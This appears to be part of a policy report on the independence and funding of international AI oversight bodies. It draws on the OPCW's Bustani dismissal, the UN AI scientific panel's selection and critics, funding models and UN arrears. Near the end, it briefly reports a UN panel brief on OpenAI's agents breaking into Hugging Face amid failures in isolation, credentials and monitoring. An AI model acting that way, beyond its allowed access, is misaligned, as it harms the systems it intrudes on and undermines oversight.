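Hiring will be especially difficult for an AI body. Many of the people who can test a frontier model have worked for one of a few companies or would like to. A ban on hiring them would leave the body short of testers. United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific bodies use private-sector knowledge in ways that avoid conflicts of interest. The body could apply this to inspectors by barring them from assessing a former employer for two years and taking them off a developer's models as soon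 as they begin negotiating a job there.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the chemical weapons organisation, the OPCW, in 1997. The parties later reappointed him unanimously for a second term, due to end in May 2005. The Chemical Weapons Convention seemed to protect him well, since it forbids the Director-General to take instructions from any government, bars governments from trying to influence him, and contains no procedure for removing him.

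In early 2002 the United States asked Bustani to resign, accusing him of mismanagement and confrontational behaviour. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have sent inspectors there while the United States was making its case against Iraq. A motion of no confidence failed in the organisation's Executive Council. The United States then took the matter to a special session of the conference, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the motion passed with the support of fewer than half of the 98 delegations that took part.

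Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal set aside his dismissal. The judges held that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that letting a conference end the term at will would expose officials to political pressure. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal in exceptional cases, but only after the person had a chance to defend themselves before an independent and impartial body.

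The tribunal awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of the term and 50,000 euros in moral damages. The organisation paid, so the government that had led the campaign against him contributed no more than its usual share. The ruling gave later heads a better legal argument, but it came too late to protect Bustani's work. By then another Director-General had held the job for almost a year.

An AI treaty could require a hearing before the conference dismisses the head. The conference might suspend the head on full pay while three outside judges took up to 60 days to examine the evidence, and it could dismiss the head only if the judges found misconduct. MIRI's first draft has no such step. The two-thirds vote that could stop a head who kept reissuing emergency limits would therefore also let ten governments remove a head who had reported an awkward fact about them.

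Governments can also replace an official by waiting for a term to end. Three days before Bustani's dismissal, members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) voted 76 to 49 to replace their chairman, Robert Watson, with Rajendra Pachauri, whom the United States supported. The year before, an ExxonMobil lobbyist had sent the White House a memo asking whether it could have Watson replaced. The memo does not prove that the company caused the result, since many developing countries had their own reasons to prefer an Indian chairman. Watson had no right to a second term, so no tribunal could have helped him. A single term of about seven years, without reappointment, would give the head of an AI body less reason to please governments or companies, but the parties would have to put up with a weak head for longer.

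### How the UN chose its scientific panel

The best current example in AI is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel, whose findings governments do not vote on. Under resolution 79/325, which the UN General Assembly adopted in August 2025, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and none can work for the UN. Members serve in a personal capacity and without pay, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*, so they still depend on their employers. Some of those employers may be governments, since the UN's *Panel Members* page lists government among members' backgrounds.

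Negotiators included an independent committee to help select members in one draft but gave governments a larger role in the next, a change that Global Partners Digital criticized in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). Under the final compromise, the Secretary-General draws up the list with "due consideration" to governments' nominations.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the list of experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The American delegation objected that the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained, and raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

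The resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and to keep their disclosures up to date if appointed. During the talks, a United Nations (2025) draft from June only encouraged disclosure, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The following United Nations draft made disclosure compulsory and dropped those words. A professor whose laboratory gets free computing time from Google may honestly think that this does not affect her judgement and declare nothing, but a reader of her report might disagree. The final text covers interests that "may affect" impartiality, which arguably includes her case, but it leaves that decision to her.

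The resolution also requires donors' contributions to be public but has no such rule for members' interests, so readers know less about the people who write the report than about the governments that help fund it.

Some of the panel members' interests are obvious. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a group of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, counted four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. They include Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, both named in Dawn's report on the UN's announcement, *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). The count leaves out Chinese companies, consultancies, shares and research grants.

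The four company employees among the Panel's 40 members cannot control a report that needs broad agreement, but they could have much more influence in a small drafting group. The Panel's first report covers seven subject areas. If a separate group of about six people wrote each one, and all four employees joined the group on AI capabilities, they would be a majority of it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested limiting the number of experts with industry ties in each working group, which would prevent this without excluding anyone from the Panel.

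An employer's interest can also make a reasonable statement harder to believe. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that Barral, asked about a former Anthropic employee's warnings at a press event on 21 September, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer, Google, benefits if the public worries less about AI, so a listener could easily dismiss her remark. The Panel's two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, also called for a calmer debate that day. The advice is more persuasive from Bengio because he has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for years.

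### The critique of the first report

The UN Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. A week later, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that readers had no way to judge how independent the Panel was. They say that this is not evidence of capture and that they do not doubt the members' integrity. They also disclose that Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

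Tucker and colleagues' most straightforward complaint is that the report names its donors but includes no declarations of interests by individual members. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database, the World Health Organization has members disclose interests before meetings, and the IPCC collects confidential forms for a standing committee to review. Tucker and colleagues prefer publication, along with a committee that can tell a member to step aside. They are right to want both, because readers can learn from a published form that an expert works for Google, but somebody must still decide whether she should write the section on Google's models.

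They also object that the report hides disagreement, which it is partly meant to record. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the text as a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Forty experts from different fields must have disagreed about something important, but a minister who reads the report cannot tell what it was. If six members thought a risk was exaggerated, it would be useful to know that and why.

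An oversight body that keeps a disagreement internal can be accused of hiding evidence, as the chemical weapons organisation was. In March 2019 its staff reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma. An internal engineering paper that questioned how the gas cylinders had got there then leaked, and Russia and Syria cited it as proof that the organisation had suppressed evidence. The organisation replied that the dissenting inspectors had not seen all the evidence, and in January 2023 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force. If the 2019 report had included the rejected argument and the reasons for rejecting it, the leak would have revealed little that was new.

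Another complaint, from Tucker and colleagues, is that the Panel relies heavily on companies' results for its own claims about what AI can do, even though it warns that companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. One of their examples is the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete. This is not the best example if the figure comes from METR, which is not a developer, though METR does need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. The general point is still sound. The Panel cannot test internal models itself, so it should label each important claim with who ran the test and whether anyone else repeated it.

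Tucker and colleagues also wonder why catastrophic risks from frontier AI get more attention than the harm existing systems already cause. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. Publishing the list of topics the Panel considered, with its reasons for ranking them, would help more than a declaration of interests, which would do little because a scientist can sincerely believe that her own subject is the most urgent.

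### Where the secretariat sits

The last complaint is about the Panel's staff. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to provide the secretariat and hoped to draw on several UN agencies. He says these agencies compete for mandates and donors' money, so their advice can be self-serving. But according to the Panel's FAQ, this office and its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinate the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. The UN also says there that the staff do not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

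That rule helps, but the office has its own policies to promote, and Gill works for Guterres, who proposed the Global Fund on AI. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* describes a UN-facilitated Global AI Fund as the Panel's proposed answer to the concentration of AI. The members may simply think the fund is a good idea. But when a panel that is not supposed to prescribe policy supports its host's main proposal, readers will want to know who suggested that it do so.

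In July the ITU convened a commission on AI whose members include the heads of Amazon and Nvidia and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*. An ITU official on loan to the Panel would help assess companies whose leaders advise the ITU.

Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat. Moving the staff out of the UN would not necessarily be better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a separate assessment that Bengio also chairs, has its secretariat at Britain's AI Security Institute, which belongs to one government. In a modest version of the firewall, the Panel would choose its own chief scientific editor and log every change to the text that a UN official requested.

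### Since the critique

The Panel does not appear to have answered Tucker and colleagues publicly. Before their article appeared, the UN had addressed independence in its FAQ, which states that members must disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest after Ahmed alleged that the Panel had close ties to donors who also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties are worth declaring, but they are more remote than a salary from an AI company, and they do not show that anyone changed a finding.

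The Panel's next publication suggests that it is willing to criticise a company. On 21 September it issued a brief on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and named both companies in the title. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the Panel found failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. However, OpenAI had already admitted the incident, so this was an easier test of the Panel's independence than a finding that a company denied.

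The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a good opportunity to make changes in its next annual report, due for the Global Dialogue in May 2027 according to its *Preliminary Report* page. The Panel can write most of the missing rules itself. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed procedures, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to work out the rest. The experts had four months to do that and write a report, so the thin methods section in the first edition is excusable, but another one would not be.

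One change that Tucker and colleagues want, publishing records of the Panel's deliberations, could do some harm because members from countries that punish dissent might then say less. The Panel could instead publish the competing arguments and the number of members who supported each, without names.

### Does independence improve results?

Ranjit Lall, a political scientist, tested whether autonomy helps international organisations in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017). He compared more than fifty of them using donor governments' performance ratings. He distinguished the autonomy that an organisation's rules give its staff from the autonomy they have in practice, which he measured partly by surveying officials. Organisations whose staff had more autonomy in practice performed better, but autonomy granted by the rules did not have the same effect.

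Lall argues that governments interfere for narrow purposes, such as steering a programme towards a favoured country, and cannot credibly promise to stop. Formal rules do little to restrain them. Staff are better protected if they have allies, such as charities, companies and other international organisations, that will resist interference. Staff also have more freedom if governments find their work hard to monitor.

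The ratings came from governments, which may have their own idea of good performance. Governments may also avoid interfering in an organisation because it already works well, a problem that Lall tried to address statistically. Most of the organisations that donors evaluate run aid programmes, which is very different work from judging whether a state has kept a treaty.

An AI inspectorate might still fit his explanation fairly well, because few governments could second-guess its technical work. But the companies could, because they would know more about their models than any inspector. If the body relied on them as allies against governments, it would become less able to criticise them. Universities, independent testing groups and national institutes would be safer allies.

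Better performance does not guarantee that people will believe a report. In the clearest experiment on belief, *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials and randomly varied each trial's quality and stated funder. The odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the summary named a drug company as the funder as when it named the government's National Institutes of Health. Doctors discounted company-funded trials even when they were well designed.

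So even good work can lose its audience because of a company connection. The study does not show how diplomats would react, since they, unlike doctors, may have a national interest in rejecting a result. It also concerns company money, not pressure from governments.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised discounted the advice too little and ended up with worse estimates. A laboratory game with small payments is very different from a UN report, but the result supports the argument that declarations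 of interest should come with a rule on stepping aside.

### Who checks an independent body?

Independence also has drawbacks. If nobody can dismiss the head, alter a report or tell the experts what to study, their mistakes are hard to correct. The experts may also answer questions that no government asked. According to Oweke, developing countries made this argument during the talks on the UN panel. They wanted governments to have some say in its administration and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke warns that scientists who are completely isolated from governments can produce findings that policymakers ignore.

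Governments have more control over the IPCC, where they help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries line by line. An AI body would do better to let governments submit questions and comment on a draft, while its experts decide what to change and publish both the comments and their replies.

The UN panel already answers to governments in limited ways. Its members' terms expire in February 2029, and its co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Assembly has stronger control through its power to decide the panel's future at the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, which puts the same pressure on the experts as on the Dialogue's co-chairs. A treaty could avoid this by guaranteeing the panel's existence for, say, six years and scheduling the decision about its future for a year without a major report.

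An AI body would need a separate way to deal with its mistakes. In its 2007 report, the IPCC wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. After it admitted the error in January 2010, the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The reviewers recommended a strict policy on conflicts of interest, which the IPCC adopted in 2011. This reform did not require governments to rewrite any science. An AI body could have a similar outside review every few years and a public procedure for correcting errors in between.

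No safeguard will make a government listen if it rejects the institution altogether. In February the United States objected to the UN having such a panel at all, so publishing every member's shareholdings would not have changed its vote. Governments that accept the body can at least promise to answer it. Under Britain's Climate Change Act, an independent committee reports each year on the government's progress, and ministers must publish a response by mid-October. An AI treaty could give each party 90 days to reply in writing to any finding about it. The party could reject the finding, but it would have to give reasons that other governments and outside experts could check.

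## Who pays, and how that affects a review

A government that can't dismiss the head of an oversight body or edit its report can still refuse to pay for the next report. In 2002 the United States reportedly threatened to withhold its dues to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, more than a fifth of the budget, if the director-general, José Bustani, kept his job.

A review's credibility depends partly on how much money the oversight body has and who provides it. Without enough money, the body cannot test models or visit sites, so its report will mostly repeat what governments and companies chose to tell it. If most of the money comes from a few payers, they can influence the body, or other governments may suspect that they do. Taking more money from the largest payer eases the shortage but makes the problem of influence worse.

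### What three treaty bodies can afford

The nuclear agency (IAEA), the chemical weapons organisation (OPCW) and the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) differ greatly in size. The IAEA budget below comes from *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025), and the OPCW budget comes from a conference decision (OPCW, 2025). The BWC budget and the staff numbers for the IAEA and OPCW are approximate.

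| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | What it can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | €442.1 million regular budget for 2026, including €171.4 million for verification | About 2,500 | Nuclear material and facilities, with its own inspectors, cameras and laboratories |
| OPCW | €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification | About 500 | Chemical plants, with 210 inspections in 2026, and old or abandoned weapons |
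| BWC Implementation Support Unit | About $2 million, including the cost of meetings | 4 | Whether a government has sent in its declaration |

The IAEA's verification budget is less than €245,000 for each of the 700 or more declared facilities. That has to cover repeated visits, equipment and laboratory analysis. The OPCW has about a fifth as much money for verification and well over 4,000 plants that it may inspect. At 210 inspections a year, it would need about two decades to visit them all once, although it visits the riskiest plants more often. The BWC unit could not inspect anything on its budget even if the parties gave it the authority.

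Before the pandemic, the OPCW inspected 241 plants a year. Its members approved 13 per cent fewer inspections for 2026 and a return to 241 for 2027. They had frozen the budget in cash terms, but India argued in *Administrative and Financial Matters* that the frozen budget could still pay for 241. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India suggested using money left over from 2024 if funds ran short in 2027, and asked the staff to save on administration rather than inspections.

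A budget freeze does more damage the longer it lasts. The IAEA's staff had proposed a budget that kept up with prices, but members chose one 3.8 per cent lower. If prices rose by 3.8 per cent a year, a budget frozen for five years would lose 17 per cent of its buying power. The European Union warned in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) that repeated freezes were real cuts and would eventually affect the agency's work, but it agreed to support the budget as it stood.

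A budget freeze would probably hurt an AI inspectorate sooner, because it would compete with technology companies for staff and chips. The OPCW's whole verification budget for 2026 would buy little more than 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at their 2025 price. A body that could not afford its own computers might have to test models on the developer's machines, where the developer would control the logs.

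### Five sources of money

| Source | Who can cut it | How fast | What it does to a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Any party, by not paying, or all of them, by freezing the budget | At the next bill, or over several years in a freeze | Staff cut tests, travel and meetings first, because salaries are harder to cut |
| Unrestricted gifts | The donor | At the next pledge | Staff can use the money where the review needs it, but cannot plan far ahead |
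| Earmarked contributions | The donor | When the grant ends, or earlier if its terms allow | Reviewers learn a lot about the donors' favourite subjects and less about others |
| Fees or levies on companies | The parties, by lowering the rate, or companies, by suing or refusing to pay | Usually months or years | The body can afford tests, but critics can say that developers pay their own inspectors |
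| Endowment | Nobody directly, but investments can lose value | Usually over several years | A small staff can keep working through a political dispute |

Assessed contributions, set on an agreed scale, are the fairest way to fund a treaty body, because every party must pay and no party pays for a particular report. Their weakness is enforcement, since a member of the UN or the OPCW normally loses its vote only once its arrears reach two years' contributions. A large payer can therefore fall far behind without penalty, or pay just enough to stay below the limit, as the United States did at the UN in 1999. The OPCW's budget decision called on 32 parties to clear their arrears or agree on a payment plan.

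Governments often use voluntary contributions to pay for work that an agency's regular budget leaves out. The IAEA listed €159.4 million of operational work for 2026 that it could do only with extra money. The OPCW relies mainly on voluntary contributions for its mission in Syria, and its members agreed to reconsider in 2026 whether the regular budget should pay more. If an AI body used voluntary contributions to investigate a serious accident, the government concerned could dismiss the findings by pointing out that its rivals had paid for them. The regular budget should therefore pay for investigations of particular countries.

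Treaties can also require the businesses they affect to pay. Under the conventions on oil pollution compensation, companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay an international fund directly, in amounts based on the quantities their governments report. The OPCW instead charges governments for some checks on their chemical weapons, but it expected to recover only about €248,000 this way in 2026.

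Companies may challenge a fee in court. The EU charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them, and Meta and TikTok sued over the amounts. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees because the Commission had used the wrong procedure to adopt the calculation method. The court left the fees in effect for up to a year so that the Commission could correct the error.

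Fees can also give companies influence over procedure. American drug companies help pay for the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new medicines, and every five years they negotiate the terms with the agency, including how quickly it should decide. An AI treaty should let its parties set the fee rate and should exclude developers from negotiations over the terms of review.

What the body charges for could also affect its reviews. A levy on each FLOP of training would be easy to justify because the largest developers would pay most, but the body would lose income whenever a review recommended less training. A flat yearly fee for each registered developer above a certain size would avoid this, though the body would still depend heavily on a few companies. If five developers provided 80 per cent of its budget in equal shares, each would provide 16 per cent. Only the two largest contributors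 to the UN's regular budget provide a larger share.

An endowment gives the most protection, but it is expensive. At a 4 per cent return, a body with the OPCW's budget would need about €2.1 billion invested before it opened. A unit the size of the BWC's would need only $50 million. Governments or foundations could realistically raise that for a small secretariat or a scientific panel, but it would not fund an inspectorate. They would also have to agree at the start that donors had no say in the body's work.

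### What earmarking does to an organisation's work

Donors like earmarked contributions because they can show their own taxpayers what the money achieved. Earmarked money grew from almost nothing in 1990 to about half the resources of international development organisations in 2020. In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023) tested whether the control donors gain by earmarking makes projects perform worse. They expected staff on earmarked projects to spend more time raising money and writing reports for donors, and less on the project.

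The study covered 7,571 projects that the World Bank and four other development organisations approved between 1990 and 2020. For the World Bank, it used the bank's own evaluators' ratings, from 1 to 6, of how well staff had done their job. It compared projects that had at least some earmarked money with projects paid for entirely from core funds, and adjusted for country, sector and year of approval.

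The earmarked projects scored 0.06 lower on average, a very small difference. The more important result is that they cost about one and a half times as much to supervise, based on roughly 3,000 projects for which the bank had released spending data.

Donors might have earmarked money for projects that were harder anyway, or that they wanted for political reasons. Heinzel and colleagues tried to account for this. Because donors prefer some types of World Bank loan to others, they used the share of earmarked projects within each loan type and year to predict which projects would be earmarked. They again found worse performance and higher costs. The method works only if loan type does not affect performance in other ways. They tried to control for such effects but could not rule them out.

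The effect of earmarking on performance varies by organisation and measure. It was statistically significant only at the World Bank and the African Development Bank. At one of the other three organisations, the International Fund for Agricultural Development, earmarked projects scored slightly higher, though the difference could be chance. At the World Bank, the effect was significant for the quality of staff work but not for whether projects met their objectives.

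Supervising a school-building loan is very different from reviewing a treaty, so the figure of one and a half times may not apply here, but the explanation for it probably does. If four governments each paid for part of an AI review and each wanted its own accounts and progress reports, a secretariat of ten might need one or two people just to produce them. Donors could reduce this work by accepting a single report on everything the secretariat spent.

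### The UN's cash shortage

UN members have been late with their compulsory dues, and donors including the United States have cut the voluntary aid that supports agencies such as the Food and Agriculture Organization, as Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026) reports.

*Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization* (United Nations, 2026) describes an old accounting rule that made late payment more damaging until 2026. When members did not pay, the UN had to spend less than its budget. The rule treated the difference as unspent money and required the UN to credit it to members, including those in arrears, although much of it had never arrived. The credits reduced members' next bills, so the UN began the following period with even less cash.

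UN members ended 2025 owing about $1.57 billion to the regular budget, compared with a budget of $3.45 billion for 2026. On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly agreed to a four-year trial under which the UN will return unspent money only if it has the cash. Without the change, it would have had to return $420 million of the regular budget in January 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the change would keep the UN going until the problem could be fixed, but would not fix it.

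The UN expected to run out of cash for its regular budget by the end of August. The United States and China, whose shares of that budget are 22 and 20 per cent, had not fully paid, according to The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026). Both made large payments in September, including $725 million from the United States. But in October members still owed $1.46 billion, over 90 per cent of it from one country, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026).

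Guterres has also been cutting costs, and the UN Secretariat now has 3,116 fewer regular-budget posts. He told the General Assembly's budget committee that "efficiency alone cannot compensate for an unstable financial foundation", according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026).

In 2025 a shortage of money led the UN to cancel some sessions of the expert committees that examine governments' reports under human rights treaties. Even small arrears can stop a meeting if a treaty has no reserve. Governments had to postpone their first formal expert talks on autonomous weapons, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, from August to November 2017 because several parties, notably Brazil, had not paid. Under an AI treaty, a three-month delay could mean that the model delegates most needed to discuss was released before they met.

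### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered officials to withdraw the United States from 66 international organisations, 31 of them connected with the UN. The list included the UN climate convention, the IPCC, and the International Law Commission, which drafted the text that became the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. For the UN bodies, withdrawal meant ending participation and funding as far as the law allowed.

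A party can leave the climate convention no sooner than a year after it gives formal notice, but it can stop paying before then. The American share was about a fifth of the secretariat's core budget. In January 2025, after Trump announced that he would leave the Paris Agreement, Bloomberg Philanthropies promised to help cover that share. The gift is useful, but the secretariat would rely on one rich man's foundation for money that a government had a duty to pay.

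Missing data are harder to replace. In 2025 the United States did not submit its annual inventory of greenhouse gas emissions to the UN climate convention. Officials had already compiled the inventory, so the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, was able to obtain it through a freedom of information request and publish it. If a government stopped testing AI models, outsiders would have no results to request.

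A government can withdraw staff it has lent faster than it can stop paying dues. In early 2025 NASA ended a contract for technical staff who supported one of the IPCC's three working groups, and American officials stayed away from a planning meeting. An AI body that borrowed its testers from the American government could lose them the same way in the middle of a review.

Trump's list did not include the IAEA or the OPCW. Governments may be more willing to keep paying inspectors who watch their rivals' weapons than staff who organise climate talks. If so, an AI inspectorate would be more likely to keep American funding than a small secretariat would, even though it would cost more. But one president's list is weak evidence, and Trump has opposed any global control of AI.

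### The UN panel's donors

The UN's scientific panel on AI has no assessed budget of its own. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. Panel members are unpaid, so the money is mainly needed for staff, travel and meetings.

In February 2026, a journalist asked UN Secretary-General Guterres how a UN that was running out of money would support the panel (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). Guterres said he was sure there would be many ways to find funds, and that he expected members to pay their dues and change the financial rules. Members changed the rules that June, but one country still owed a large amount in overdue dues.

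The panel's first report named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. Tucker and colleagues objected that the report did not give the amounts, the conditions or the split between money and in-kind help. Readers can't tell whether Spain paid for a single workshop or most of the secretariat. Tucker and colleagues also found it awkward that a panel concerned about the concentration of AI power relied on three rich countries and a fund built on technology wealth. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, disclosed that it had also received money from the Omidyar Network.

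They recommend that donors pay into a common pool, so that no government funds a particular piece of work. This would prevent a donor from paying only for a chapter it liked, but a donor that provided half the pool could still threaten to leave. The panel should publish each donor's share as well as its name, and could refuse more than, say, a fifth of its voluntary money from any one source. Under that limit, the panel might have to turn down money when it is short of funds, and smaller donors would need to make up the difference.

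### When a party withholds 22 per cent

Suppose an AI oversight body has a yearly budget of 100. Salaries, offices and secure computers take 80, and those costs are fixed in the short term. The other 20 pays for model evaluations and meetings. A party with a share of 22 dislikes the last report and refuses to pay. The body receives 78, which is 2 short of its fixed costs and leaves nothing for evaluations or meetings. By withholding less than a quarter of the budget, the party has stopped the whole review, even though the body can still pay nearly all its staff.

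The shortfall would grow if the body had copied the UN's old rule of crediting unspent money to all parties according to their shares. If the body cut its spending to 78, it would have to credit the other 22 as unspent, even though it had never received that money. The other parties would receive 17 of the 22 and pay only 61 the next year. If the first party again paid nothing, the body's cash would have fallen by 39 per cent in two years because of a party responsible for 22 per cent of the budget.

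The table compares some protections, assuming the party withholds its share for two years and the body no longer gives credits for money it never received.

| Protection | Left for evaluations and meetings, year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Reserve of 8.3, one month's budget | 6.3 | 0 |
| Reserve of 22 | 20 | 0 |
| No party pays more than 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cap of 10 and a reserve of 10 | 20 | 10 |
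| Party paid for three years before the dispute | 20 | 20 |

A reserve works best for late payments. The missing 22 is about 1.8 a month, so a reserve of 8.3 would cover the gap for four and a half months. The EU's members support raising the IAEA's reserve to one month's regular budget, and the OPCW aims to keep five to six weeks' spending. Neither reserve would be enough if a large payer refused to pay for a full year. By October 2025, the UN had borrowed all of its main reserve, the Working Capital Fund (United Nations, 2025).

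A cap on each party's share of the budget gives lasting protection because it keeps the body from depending too heavily on any one party. It also makes influence harder to buy. But the other parties must pay more. If the two largest shares were 22 and 20 per cent, as at the UN, a cap of 10 per cent would raise the other parties' combined share from 58 to 80 per cent, so they would pay 38 per cent more in total. Many of them would have no frontier developers and would reasonably ask why the United States and China should pay less than they can afford. A levy on companies could fill the gap instead, provided the cap also applied to each developer.

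Multi-year funding protects a review from financial pressure only if parties pay in advance. A new government can break a three-year pledge, and the US Congress normally approves spending one year at a time. Even parties that paid in advance would regain their leverage when the next payment came due. The treaty should set that date well after the review conference, so that a party could not withhold three years' money while delegates were still negotiating the report.

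The cheapest protection may be a separate account that the staff can use only for the review. They could spend a general reserve of the same size on salaries. In this example, the parties would deposit 20 in the separate account before each three-year cycle, enough for one year of evaluations and meetings, and save most of it for the year of the conference. If a large party refused to pay, the head would have to leave posts vacant or delay buying computers, but the parties would still get their report and meeting.
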